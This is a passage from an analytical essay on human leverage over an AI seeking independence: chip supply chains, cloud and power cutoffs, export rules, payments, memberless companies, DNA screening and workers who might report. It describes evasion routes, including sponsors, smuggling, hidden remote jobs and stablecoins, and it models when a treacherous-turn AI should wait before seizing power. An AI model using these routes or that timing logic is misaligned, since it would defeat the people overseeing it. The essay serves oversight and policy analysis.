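| Most advanced lithography machines | One | Good for the machines, none for the chips' later use | Many years | Years | High |
| Leading-edge chip plants | Two or three | Good for the design, poor for later use | Years | Months | Very high |
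| Chip sales | A few designers, many resellers | Good at the first sale, poor after it | Months | Months | Moderate |
| Data centres | Many | Good for size, mixed for use | Months to years | Minutes | High for other tenants |
| Cloud accounts | A few large, many small | Fairly good | Hours to days | Minutes | Low, if it is the right account |
| Power to one site | Usually one | Good for the amount, none for use | Months to years | Minutes to days | Low to moderate |

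No link in the chain does well on every test. The scarcest inputs are at the start, where a cut is slow to take effect and affects everybody. Cuts at the end are quick and precise, but that is where an AI has the most alternatives.

### Lithography machines and chip plants

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) found a similar concentration further along the supply chain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2020 TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers, and Samsung made the rest. NVIDIA designed more than 90 percent of data-centre graphics processors, which do most AI computing.

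Those shares are several years old, and NVIDIA's may be lower today because Google and Amazon also design AI chips. But TSMC makes chips for them too, so having more designers does not help a buyer whom TSMC will not serve.

The Netherlands has authority over ASML, Taiwan over TSMC and the United States over NVIDIA, so these governments usually have to cooperate to use the companies as a chokepoint. The United States partly avoids this need through a rule that applies its export law to foreign goods made with American technology.

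Neither ASML nor TSMC could easily act against one particular AI. A lithography machine prints whatever design the plant loads, and the plant makes processors for phones as well as for data centres. Nobody at either company can tell which AI will run on a given chip. They could slow the growth of the whole industry, but that would include the AI systems that people are happy with. But an AI trying to build its own chip industry would have to order lithography machines or copy them, and ASML would almost certainly notice an unfamiliar customer for an EUV machine.

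### Stopping growth and stopping a running system

Chips keep working after the factory that made them closes. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and all production stops today. A year from now, AI systems would have half the chips they would otherwise have had, but almost as many as they have today. The halt would badly hurt an AI that needed a much larger industry before it could do without people, but would hardly affect one that already had enough chips to carry out its plans.

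Closing a cloud account or disconnecting a data centre stops the programs there within minutes. As Sastry and colleagues explain, users reach a chip through its holder's network equipment, so the holder can always unplug the network or the power. They call this property excludability, and it is one reason they consider compute easier to govern than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

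But whoever holds the hardware decides who can use it. In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies own the AI's headquarters on paper, and they would not unplug it. Authorities would then have to find the building and get a court or the police to act. A supplier can refuse to deliver chips to such a customer, but has much less influence once they have arrived. Closing an account is quick, but if the AI has copies on other machines, it removes only some of the AI's capacity and warns it that somebody is looking.

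Ordering a cutoff through the law can take much longer than carrying it out. The *Notice of Final Determination* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, bars the network company RETN from selling internet connections, cloud services and data-centre space to American customers. The case number dates from 2025, the notice appeared on December 1, and RETN has until January 1 to stop. The order shows that the United States can now force some of the internet cutoffs that Farrell and Newman thought its institutions did not allow, though it applies to one company's American business and not to a whole country. A month's notice is sensible when customers need time to find another supplier, but an AI could use that month to move elsewhere.

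### Data centres and cloud accounts

Large data centres are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centres drawing more than 100 megawatts, the largest class, existed in 2023, which is few enough for inspectors to visit. There are certainly more now, but each new one still needs land, building permits, cooling and a grid connection.

A cloud provider can see who pays, how many chips a customer rents and roughly how hard the chips work, but it is harder to know what they are computing. Training a large model ties up thousands of chips for a long time, so it tends to stand out. Running a few copies of a finished model takes much less computing power and looks like ordinary business use. This is the main reason Sastry and colleagues expect control over compute to work better for AI development than for small deployments.

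They describe several ways to improve visibility and enforcement, though they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable:

- Cloud providers and developers could report large training runs to a regulator.
- An international registry could record who owns each AI chip.
- Monitoring software could confirm a few facts about a customer's work, such as whether it is training a large model, without revealing the rest.
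- Manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data with one another, so that nobody could join thousands of them into a cluster able to train a large model.
- A chip could refuse to work unless a regulator had authorised it remotely.
- A large training run could require approval from several parties, much as some safes need two keys.

Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies should act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. The companies would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and help enforce the rules.

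Most of these measures concern training. A trained AI trying to earn money, hire people and run more copies of itself might never start a large training run. Remote authorisation is the exception, because it could stop a chip from working years after its sale, whoever owned it. That would fix the biggest weakness of upstream control. It would also give whoever ran the system power over much of the world's computing, and an AI that broke in could use that power against everyone else. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets.

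To limit these risks, they recommend leaving small amounts of compute alone. This is a reasonable protection for ordinary users, but it means accepting that an AI could run unnoticed on a small scale.

A customer check requires a supplier to establish who its customer is, as banks must. It would catch an AI that rented servers under an invented name. But the agent that runs Andon Market has a real company behind it, Andon Labs, and a check would find real directors and a real bank account. An AI with a willing sponsor would also pass, so a provider would have to ask what the customer was doing as well. An AI running on its developer's own servers needs no account, and only the developer can see what is happening and switch it off. Checks on buyers also miss stolen compute, although owners can expel an intruder once they detect one.

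### Electricity

A data centre usually depends on the one power company that serves its area, though there are thousands of power companies worldwide. That company knows how much power the site draws and can tell from this how much computing is going on, but not whose it is. A 100-megawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes, and nobody can connect one to the grid without applying first.

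Disconnecting a site from the grid takes effect quickly, though not always at once. Batteries and diesel generators can keep a data centre running for hours or days, and some newer sites have their own gas turbines. The generators and turbines still need fuel, so the authorities would have to stop pipeline or tanker deliveries as well as the grid supply. For now, waiting lists for turbines and transformers also make lost power hard to replace.

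Solar panels need no fuel. Because the sun shines only part of the time, a site that used 100 megawatts day and night would need something like 500 megawatts of panels, plus batteries. The panels might cover ten square kilometres. An AI that owned such a site would not depend on the power company, but the site would be easy to find by satellite. Binder's fast-doubling solar design would eventually remove the dependence on panel makers too, but only for an AI that already had plenty of robots.

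Electricity use is a poor way to find an AI running on a few servers. A server with eight modern chips draws about 10 kilowatts, no more than a handful of homes. It could run roughly 80 human-level AIs if each needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, as Karnofsky assumes. A few servers would not look unusual in an office building.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Until November 2026, American export law let data centres rent out chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This was allowed because the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not an export.

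The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, closes much of this gap. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide significant compute to foreign companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres, foreign chip plants and exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns them. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use.

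Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A data centre that takes on such a customer later needs a licence then. This gives the government some hold over chips that have already left the country, but only if the data centre's owner cares about future supplies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, calls some of the rule's assertions about past deals contestable.

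"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across all the data centres that work together as one. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For 16-bit numbers, the threshold comes to

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second,

or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. About 750 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, can do this, and they would draw roughly a megawatt. By Karnofsky's estimate they could also run 7,500 human-level AIs. The threshold suits a rule meant to stop rival countries from building advanced AI systems. A rule meant to catch an escaped AI early would need a much lower one, and would then cover a great many ordinary businesses.

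A lower threshold would not be enough, because the new rule sorts customers by the country where they are headquartered. An AI that worked through an American company would look like an American customer.

Other duties are weaker or still under discussion. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model, but running more copies of a finished model does not trigger that duty. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would allow cloud providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One sponsor said it would give companies the "legal clarity" to do so, which suggests that some providers are unsure whether they may report their suspicions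 now.

### Knowing where chips are

A third proposal would track the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to check whether anyone has diverted the advanced chips they export. The Commerce Department could choose the method, such as inspections, company statements or a signal from the chip.

The signal method can rely on a physical limit. A trusted server sends a message, the chip answers with a code that only it can produce, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back after a time *t*, the chip is at most

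*d* = *ct*/2

away, where *c* is the speed of light. An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer.

The chip industry has reportedly said different things in public and in private about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports. NVIDIA did not confirm this, and Foster said its representatives never put it in writing. Three companies that make tracking technology have told Congress that tracking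 would speed up export approvals and increase chip sales, but acknowledged that they would profit from the law.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) sees two weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and it provides for "periodic" inspections without saying that they must be unannounced. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

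A location check would help to find smuggled chips. It would be less useful against an AI renting chips in an approved data centre, since those chips would be where they should be. It could still help if an AI's allies bought chips and moved them to a private site, provided that somebody investigated when a chip moved or stopped responding to checks.

### Export controls on China as a test

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the best available test of how well restricting chips works against a determined buyer. They have been in place for four years with broad political support, and the government knew from the start whom it wanted to stop.

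The controls have clearly made things harder for Chinese companies. Buyers would have little reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad if they could get equally good ones at home. The delay is hard to estimate in months or years, because nobody knows how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without the controls, and Chinese developers had a strong reason to make better use of the chips they had.

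Smuggling has been one way around the controls. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet summarising an NBC report. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the smuggling as large-scale and says it undermines the controls. The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government thinks chips sent there are especially likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

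The $2.5 billion in the March case is less than 1 percent of the five largest American technology firms' capital spending in 2025. A leak of that size is tolerable if the controls are meant to keep China's AI industry smaller than America's, but it would not be if they were meant to keep chips away from a dangerous AI. If each chip and its share of a server costs $40,000, the money would buy about 60,000 chips, enough to run about 600,000 human-level AIs on Karnofsky's figures.

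Remote rental was a larger gap, and it was legal. The Bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) But the rule came four years after the first controls. On Binder's figures, a government that took as long to close a gap once full automation was possible could finish just as the AI stopped needing its suppliers.

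China has also made more of its own chips. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had produced without EUV machines. Older lithography machines can make such chips by printing each layer in several steps, but this costs more and wastes more chips. The lack of EUV machines seems to have slowed China's chipmaking but not stopped it. Lithography has lasted best of the chokepoints in this test, which fits the table, where it has the fewest suppliers and takes the longest to replace.

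An AI would be weaker than China in most respects, with no trillion-dollar budget, border or industry of its own, but it could hide from suppliers more easily. Controls on chip sales to China leaked even though everyone knew who the target was, and controls would probably leak more if sellers had to work out which customers were secretly buying for an AI. China might also shelter an AI that promised to help it catch up, and the AI could then use Chinese chips without smuggling them.

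### Cheaper computation and open models

Leverage over chips weakens when an AI can do more with each one. Let *C* be the total computing speed available to an AI and *c* the speed that one copy needs, so that it can run *C*/*c* copies. Suppose nobody sells it any more chips, a fraction *δ* of those it has fail each year, and better software halves *c* every *h* years. If it starts with *n*₀ copies, then after *t* years it can run

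*n*(*t*) = *n*₀ (1 − *δ*)^*t* · 2^(*t*/*h*).

If a tenth of the AI's chips fail each year and it gets no new ones, the number of copies it can run still grows as long as software improvements halve *c*, the computing power each copy needs, at least once every 6.6 years. If *c* halves every year, then after five years the AI has lost 41 percent of its hardware but can run almost 19 times as many copies as at the start. Cotra expects such savings to run out eventually, but they could offset a boycott for several years.

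Thresholds become outdated for the same reason. If regulators watch for customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, AI systems will be able to do more each year while staying under that limit. Regulators can lower the limit to keep up, but each reduction flags more customers who have done nothing wrong.

Some developers give up another kind of control by publishing their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then download the model, run it and modify it, including by removing its safety training. The developer of a closed model can switch it off on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights. The January 2025 rule that would have placed export controls on some model weights never took effect in practice, and the November rule formally rescinded it, according to Morrison Foerster.

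Anyone who downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to run it, so chips remain a chokepoint. But open weights make it less useful to guard the few companies that train the most advanced models, because a capable AI could be running on any suitable server in the world. Sastry and colleagues expect the most powerful models to keep needing many closely connected chips, which would confine them to data centres. If so, regulators will be able to monitor the strongest systems much more easily than older models that have become cheap to run.

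An AI small enough to go unnoticed would be far from self-sufficient. A few servers can hold hundreds of copies of it, but they cannot make an electrical transformer or a silicon wafer. To build an industry, the AI would need far more compute and a lot of other equipment, and its orders would become harder to hide as they grew. Until it had its own factories, it would have to buy all this or find someone willing to provide it.

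## Money, legal standing, suppliers and workers as points of control

To buy equipment or hire people, an AI needs a way to pay, a legal name to sign with, firms that will sell to it and workers who will help. People control all of these, though less tightly than a few companies control chips. The table again gives rough judgements on the same five tests.

| Input | Suppliers | Visibility of use | Time to replace | Time for a cut to bite | Cost to others |
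|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Two main networks, thousands of banks | Good for the account holder, poor for who is really in charge | Days to weeks | Days to weeks | Low |
| Cryptocurrency | Many | Good for amounts, poor for names | Minutes to hours | Minutes, if an issuer can freeze it | Low |
| A company to act through | Any willing owner | Poor | Days | Months | Low |
| Made-to-order DNA | Dozens of firms | Good for the order | Days to weeks | At once, before delivery | Low |
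| Casual and remote workers | Millions of people | A fragment each | Hours to days | At once | Low |
| Chip-plant specialists | Thousands of people | Good within their own job | Years | Hours to weeks | Very high |

### How banks cut off spammers

Spammers have found it hard to do business when banks refuse to handle their payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced spam from the email to the bank. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and picked out those selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They identified the sales organisation behind each site and placed more than 100 orders. The company that issued their payment cards told them which bank had collected the money, which shoppers cannot normally see.

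Researchers got bank details for 76 purchases from sites advertised in spam, and only 13 banks had handled them. Three banks served the sites behind more than 95 percent of the spam. That figure is a share of spam, not of money, and it assumes that all sites selling for the same organisation used the same bank, as nearly all the ones they tested did.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too, but easier to replace. One Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the web addresses, but a spammer could get a new address elsewhere for less than a dollar. A new merchant account, which lets a business take card payments, required days or weeks of checks, and the researchers found no one who would open one in under five days. They kept ordering for another four months. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one bank appeared that the researchers had not already seen.

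Companies whose products the spammers were counterfeiting soon put this to use. From late 2011 they made test purchases, identified the bank that had taken the payment and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied about 170 of these complaints, along with 429 successful orders they had placed themselves with 40 sales organisations. The merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint in all but a few cases.

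Sellers usually stayed in business after losing an account. After a complaint, 69 percent took their next payment through a different bank, compared with 45 percent when an account had closed without a complaint. In 21 percent of cases the researchers could not buy from the seller again, only slightly more than the 18 percent without a complaint. But switching banks was expensive. Banks that accepted these risky sellers commonly held back a tenth of the sellers' revenue for three to six months, and a seller dropped by its bank could lose more than $1 million.

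The campaign against pirated software did much better, because one manufacturer pursued all the sellers and complained about each new account they opened. One member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later the same person wrote that all the programmes had closed, though the researchers knew of two that survived.

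Simple arithmetic suggests why persistence mattered. Suppose an account lasts *a* days before a bank closes it, and the seller then needs *r* days to open another. The seller can take payments for a fraction of the time equal to

*a* / (*a* + *r*).

If accounts last 30 days and take a week to replace, the seller is in business 81 percent of the time. If complaints get accounts closed in three days, this falls to 30 percent. A seller with spare accounts would be in business more often than this, so investigators have to find the spare accounts as well.

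### Would the same thing work on an AI?

Spammers advertise to millions of strangers, which makes them easy to find and buy from. An AI that traded shares or sold programming work to a few businesses would have no public shop where an investigator could make a test purchase.

A complaint also had to come from someone who had been wronged. The two surviving software sellers had stopped offering the complaining manufacturer's products, so it no longer had grounds to object. An AI that paid its bills and delivered what it sold might never give anyone grounds to complain. Banks also look for suspicious customers themselves, but American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and a small company with steady income and growing cloud bills would probably not stand out.

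Cryptocurrency makes it harder to cut off an AI's money, because a program can hold it without a bank account. Some sellers tried Bitcoin after losing their card accounts, but McCoy and colleagues found that this had not worked as of 2012. They thought the success of such alternatives depended on how familiar and convenient customers found them. Familiarity and convenience would matter less to an AI whose customers were businesses or other AI agents. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a standard that lets programs pay each other in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar.

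Stablecoins restore some of the control, because the company that issues one can freeze the tokens at a given address. The GENIUS Act, an American law passed in July 2025, requires issuers to be able to do this when they receive a lawful order. Most large economies also require exchanges to check the identity of customers who turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. An AI might rent a few servers without using an exchange, but a company that makes electrical transformers or lithography machines would probably want a bank transfer from a customer it could identify. Money is therefore a better point of control over an AI trying to build an industry than over one trying to stay small.

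Payments an agent makes for a user are easier to trace because they come from the user's own card or account. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced systems that help shops recognise purchases by approved agents. A bank may then know that software made the purchase and which customer authorised it, but it won't know whether the customer understood what the purchase was for.

### Companies with nobody in them

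American law does not recognise software as a legal person, so an AI cannot own a server, sign a lease or employ anyone in its own name. A company can do all of these, and Andon Labs does them for the shop its AI manages. This gives human owners some leverage, because they can dismiss the AI or close the company.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that existing law may let an AI do without an owner by using a limited liability company (LLC), a form of business whose owners are called members. An LLC's operating agreement sets out how it makes decisions, and *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) points out that this agreement can give legal force to an algorithm's decisions. A founder could set up an LLC, adopt an agreement that it will do what the software decides, transfer the software and equipment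 to it, and leave. The LLC would then have no members, and the software would decide what the LLC bought and signed.

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern answers the lawyer Matthew Scherer, who thinks courts would not allow this. New York law defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and Scherer concludes that a company whose last member has left is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the same law lets an LLC continue without members in some situations, so the definition cannot rule out LLCs without members. Scherer has also argued that the law's use of personal pronouns for managers implies that managers must be human. Bayern answers that companies have managed other companies for decades.

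Bayern seems right about the definition, but it does not fully establish his conclusion. Legislators who let a company go without members for a while may still have expected someone to become a member. He has two further arguments that do not depend on New York law. First, lawyers could write an agreement that keeps members on paper but leaves them practically powerless. Second, one permissive state would be enough, because other states generally accept the internal rules of a company formed elsewhere.

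Bayern describes what he thinks the law allows, and he accepts that legislatures could change it. A memberless company would still have to obey the law, and it would lose any lawsuit by default if its software did not hire a lawyer. Bayern quotes a critic who wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting his premises. This seems to overstate the importance of a point of company law, because an AI with a willing human owner can already have most of the same powers, and the owner could also deal with the bank in person.

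Outsiders may have trouble identifying the owner. A 2021 law was supposed to make most small American companies report their real owners to the Treasury Department, but in March 2025 the department exempted companies formed in the United States.

### Laws for and against AI personhood

By September 2026, four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) had banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law, which predates ChatGPT, also denies personhood to animals and the environment. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) counts similar bills in 12 states since then. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). A Missouri bill, *HB 1769*, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying.

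AI systems had no legal rights to lose, so the main effect of these laws is to stop judges from granting any. As AI Frontiers notes, the laws leave open whether software may run a company, the question that matters most for leverage. A state that wanted to keep people in charge could instead require every company to have a human who can overrule its software and is answerable for what it does.

An AI Frontiers article opposes the bans partly because legal status might make an AI easier to control. A court could fine an AI that owned property, or bar it from using compute, and the AI might obey the law to avoid these penalties. The article also acknowledges that an AI could use property rights to gain wealth and power. The threat of a fine would be much weaker for an AI that expected to be beyond the courts' reach in a year than for one that expected to remain subject to them for a long time.

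Argentina's government, by contrast, sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to create "non-human corporations", which AI agents could run without any human shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) found that even the most autonomous format in the bill would require several people. A human representative would have to sign wherever the law requires a person's signature, and a human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it was formed. Companies subject to anti-money-laundering rules would also need a human compliance officer.

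The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that AI-run companies would leave nobody clearly accountable. President Javier Milei replied in the Presidencia de la Nación's *Comunicado Oficial Número 149* (2026) that a company has assets its victims can claim, and that a court can dissolve it. He also argued that Harari contradicted himself by saying both that an AI would be reckless because nobody could imprison it and that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI would be like death. Milei concluded that AI-run companies would probably be more careful than human ones. But an AI that would do anything to avoid bankruptcy might also break the law.

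Milei has a point about assets, since a registered company is easier to pursue than an anonymous program. But an AI that wanted to avoid attention could use a sponsor's ordinary corporation instead of registering as a non-human one. Ybarra reported in *Senado* (2026) that a Senate committee took the bill up again in August after a long pause.

### Identifying agents

It would help suppliers to know which AI they were dealing with and who was responsible for it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single running copy. Anyone dealing with that instance could then look up information about it, which might include who had deployed it and whether it had caused trouble before. They thought identifiers would be most worthwhile where an AI could have a large effect, for instance when it moves money or contacts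 people.

A bank could refuse to serve any AI agent without an identifier. But an AI could get around this by posing as a human, so the bank would also have to ask its human customers to prove that they were human. Those customers would lose considerable privacy.

*How to Count AIs* explains why even honest agents are hard to identify. In its hypothetical example, someone asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies, and they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

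According to *How to Count AIs*, courts need to know which human is responsible for an AI's action, much as banks need to know their customers. They also need to know which AI to punish, which is harder because an AI can split, merge or delete itself. The article argues that Chan's identifiers address only the problem of finding the responsible human.

Its own solution is an "A-corp", a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. The company would hold the money and computing power that its AIs needed, and no contract or payment would be legally valid unless it carried the company's digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have a reason to give the certificate only to other AIs that shared their goals, because they could lose everything if they chose carelessly. Over time, badly managed A-corps would run out of money, and each of the survivors would behave like a single agent that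 a court could usefully fine.

This would make it much easier to trace a harmful purchase to an owner. It would do less to reveal an AI's plans beforehand, since the certificate shows which company placed an order but not why.

### Suppliers who can recognise a dangerous order

A few suppliers sell products so specialised that an order can itself be a warning. The best-known example is firms that make DNA to order, and Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario depended on such commercial laboratories. Many of these firms compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the product, so they can refuse an order before shipping it. The burden on other customers is small, since few of them want anything on the list.

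Screening of gene synthesis orders has been mostly voluntary. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has had common rules since 2009. In 2024 the US government published a framework that would require anyone spending federal research money to buy from a company that screens. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new framework. Neither the original nor the planned new version was meant to bind buyers who used only private money. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law.

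Screening is voluntary, so a customer refused by one firm can try another that does not screen. A law requiring every seller to screen would close this gap within one country, but not across borders.

Screening orders might prevent a particular catastrophe, but it would be hard to extend to everything an AI needs to become independent. Suppliers can use a list of dangerous DNA sequences because most customers have no reason to order them. But an AI building a power station would order the same electrical transformers and other equipment as anyone else building one, so suppliers would have to judge the customer instead of the order. Screening would be easier for machines with very few buyers, such as ASML's lithography machines.

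### What workers can see and refuse

Workers can notice things that never appear in a bank record. An electrician sees what is inside a building, and a technician may know that a machine is not doing what is described in its paperwork. Workers can also refuse to do the work.

Each person who works for an AI may see only a small part of the project. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and most of them did not know what they were making. The army had to impose that secrecy. An AI that posted small jobs on a site such as RentAHuman would get some of the same secrecy without having to impose it, because people doing an hour's work do not expect to hear about the whole project.

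The number of workers makes a large difference to the chance that someone speaks up. Suppose that each of *n* workers independently has a probability *r* of noticing something wrong and reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If each worker's chance of reporting the project, *r*, is one in a thousand, a project with 50 workers has about a 5 percent chance of producing at least one report. With 1,000 workers the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 a report is almost certain. These figures assume that workers decide independently and are equally likely to report. In practice, workers talk to each other, and a specialist at the centre of a project sees far more than a courier. Still, this is another reason to track how many people an AI needs, as Cotra suggests. As that number falls, people lose bargaining power, and fewer workers are in a position to report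 the project.

A report also has to reach somebody who can act on it. A bank clerk who suspects money laundering has a procedure to follow, but a builder who thinks a customer might secretly be an AI would probably not know whom to tell, and might expect the police not to take the report seriously.

One worker can raise the alarm, but it usually takes many to stop a project. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract because it did not want to lose its engineers, but the military continued the work with other contractors.

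Workers who are hard to replace have more power. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports along the east and Gulf coasts of the United States, partly because they feared automation. They went back after three days with a promised pay rise of about 62 percent over six years. A strike by specialists in Taiwan's chip plants could do more damage, but it would harm too many others to be justified by a suspicion about one AI.

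### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea is the closest real case of a hidden employer that gets income from ordinary firms. It has placed thousands of computer workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and it takes most of their wages. In 2024 a United Nations panel reported estimates that this brought in $250 million to $600 million a year.

The scheme relied on willing helpers in the companies' own countries. In July 2025 an American court sentenced one of them, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her part of the operation had reached 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. No single employer was paying an unusual amount for a programmer.

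Hiring checks often failed to catch these workers. The American government published a list of warning signs in 2022, but the security company KnowBe4 still hired one of the workers in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. It found out only when its software detected malicious programs on the new employee's computer, almost as soon as it was in use. In other cases, investigators found one helper and then traced the many workers that person had assisted.

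A background check can confirm that a person exists and has a clean record, but not that the applicant is that person. Meeting new employees in person would largely solve this problem. An AI would find such a meeting especially hard to attend, though it could send a human ally. Many companies also hire remotely because they do not want to fly everyone in. Checks after hiring may be more useful, since most of the evidence that exposed these workers came from what they did on the job or from links between them.

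An AI could hold far more jobs at once than a North Korean worker can, but companies that can openly rent an AI for a few dollars an hour will offer fewer remote jobs at human wages. If an AI earned $600 million a year this way, it could buy about 15,000 chips at $40,000 each, enough to run 150,000 human-level AIs by Karnofsky's figures. That income would be only 2 percent of the $30 billion a year in Binder's slower example of an industry growing from a small seed. Hidden wages could therefore pay for a large population of AIs long before they could pay for an industry to sustain them.

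### Noticing and stopping

Workers and specialised suppliers are the most likely to notice an AI's unusual activity, because they see what it is doing. Banks and stablecoin issuers are better placed to stop it from buying more. They can block one customer within days or even minutes without harming many others, but someone has to tell them which customer to block. Owner registers and agent identifiers would help investigators identify that customer by tracing a suspicious building to the company behind it, and then to the company's accounts.

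Legal standing alone is a poor point of control over an AI, because dissolving a company can take months in court and a sponsor can form a new one in days. Freezing money works faster, but it would not switch off servers or take back equipment that the AI's allies had already bought. A freeze is therefore most useful early, while the AI still has much to buy.

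## Whether people would use their leverage in time

People could control every chokepoint an AI relies on and still fail to use any of them. A bank can freeze an account and a power company can disconnect a building, but only if someone notices that something is wrong, has the authority to act and is willing to accept the damage this would cause.

### Reasons for an AI to wait

An AI planning what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would hide its aims until people could no longer stop it. It would have reason to do this even if it didn't care about its own survival, because it would fail at almost any task if somebody switched it off first. Until then, it would behave much like an AI that really was helpful, so good behaviour while an AI still depends on people is weak evidence of good aims.

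A simple model suggests how long such an AI would wait. Let *s*(*t*) be the chance that an attempt to seize power at time *t* would succeed, and suppose people discover hidden aims at a constant rate *h*. The AI gets to time *t* undiscovered with probability e^(−*ht*), so its overall chance of success is *s*(*t*)e^(−*ht*). Waiting pays as long as

*s*′(*t*) / *s*(*t*) > *h*.

If the AI's chance of success doubles every year, the left side is ln 2, or 0.69. The AI should then keep waiting unless people have a more than 50% chance of catching it each year. Better monitoring would catch some AIs and push others into acting early, while they were still weak.

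An AI that waits also risks being replaced. The AI shop manager Luna ran on at least three versions of Claude in about eight months. A model that planned to wait five years might be replaced by one that did not share its aims. Some AIs might therefore act too soon and fail, which would give people a much clearer warning than any test.

The main counterargument is that nobody can hide an industry, because mines, power lines and robot factories appear in planning applications, customs records and satellite images, and thousands of workers see them. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could build much in secret. But it may only have to hide what the factories are for, as in *AI 2027*, where people welcome them. Physical evidence could help investigators decide where to look, but to learn what the AI intended, they would need its own records, tests of its behaviour or an employee willing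 to talk.

Even an open attack may leave officials unsure who is behind it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. Officials would have much less evidence if an AI were only buying transformers.

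### The cost of switching off

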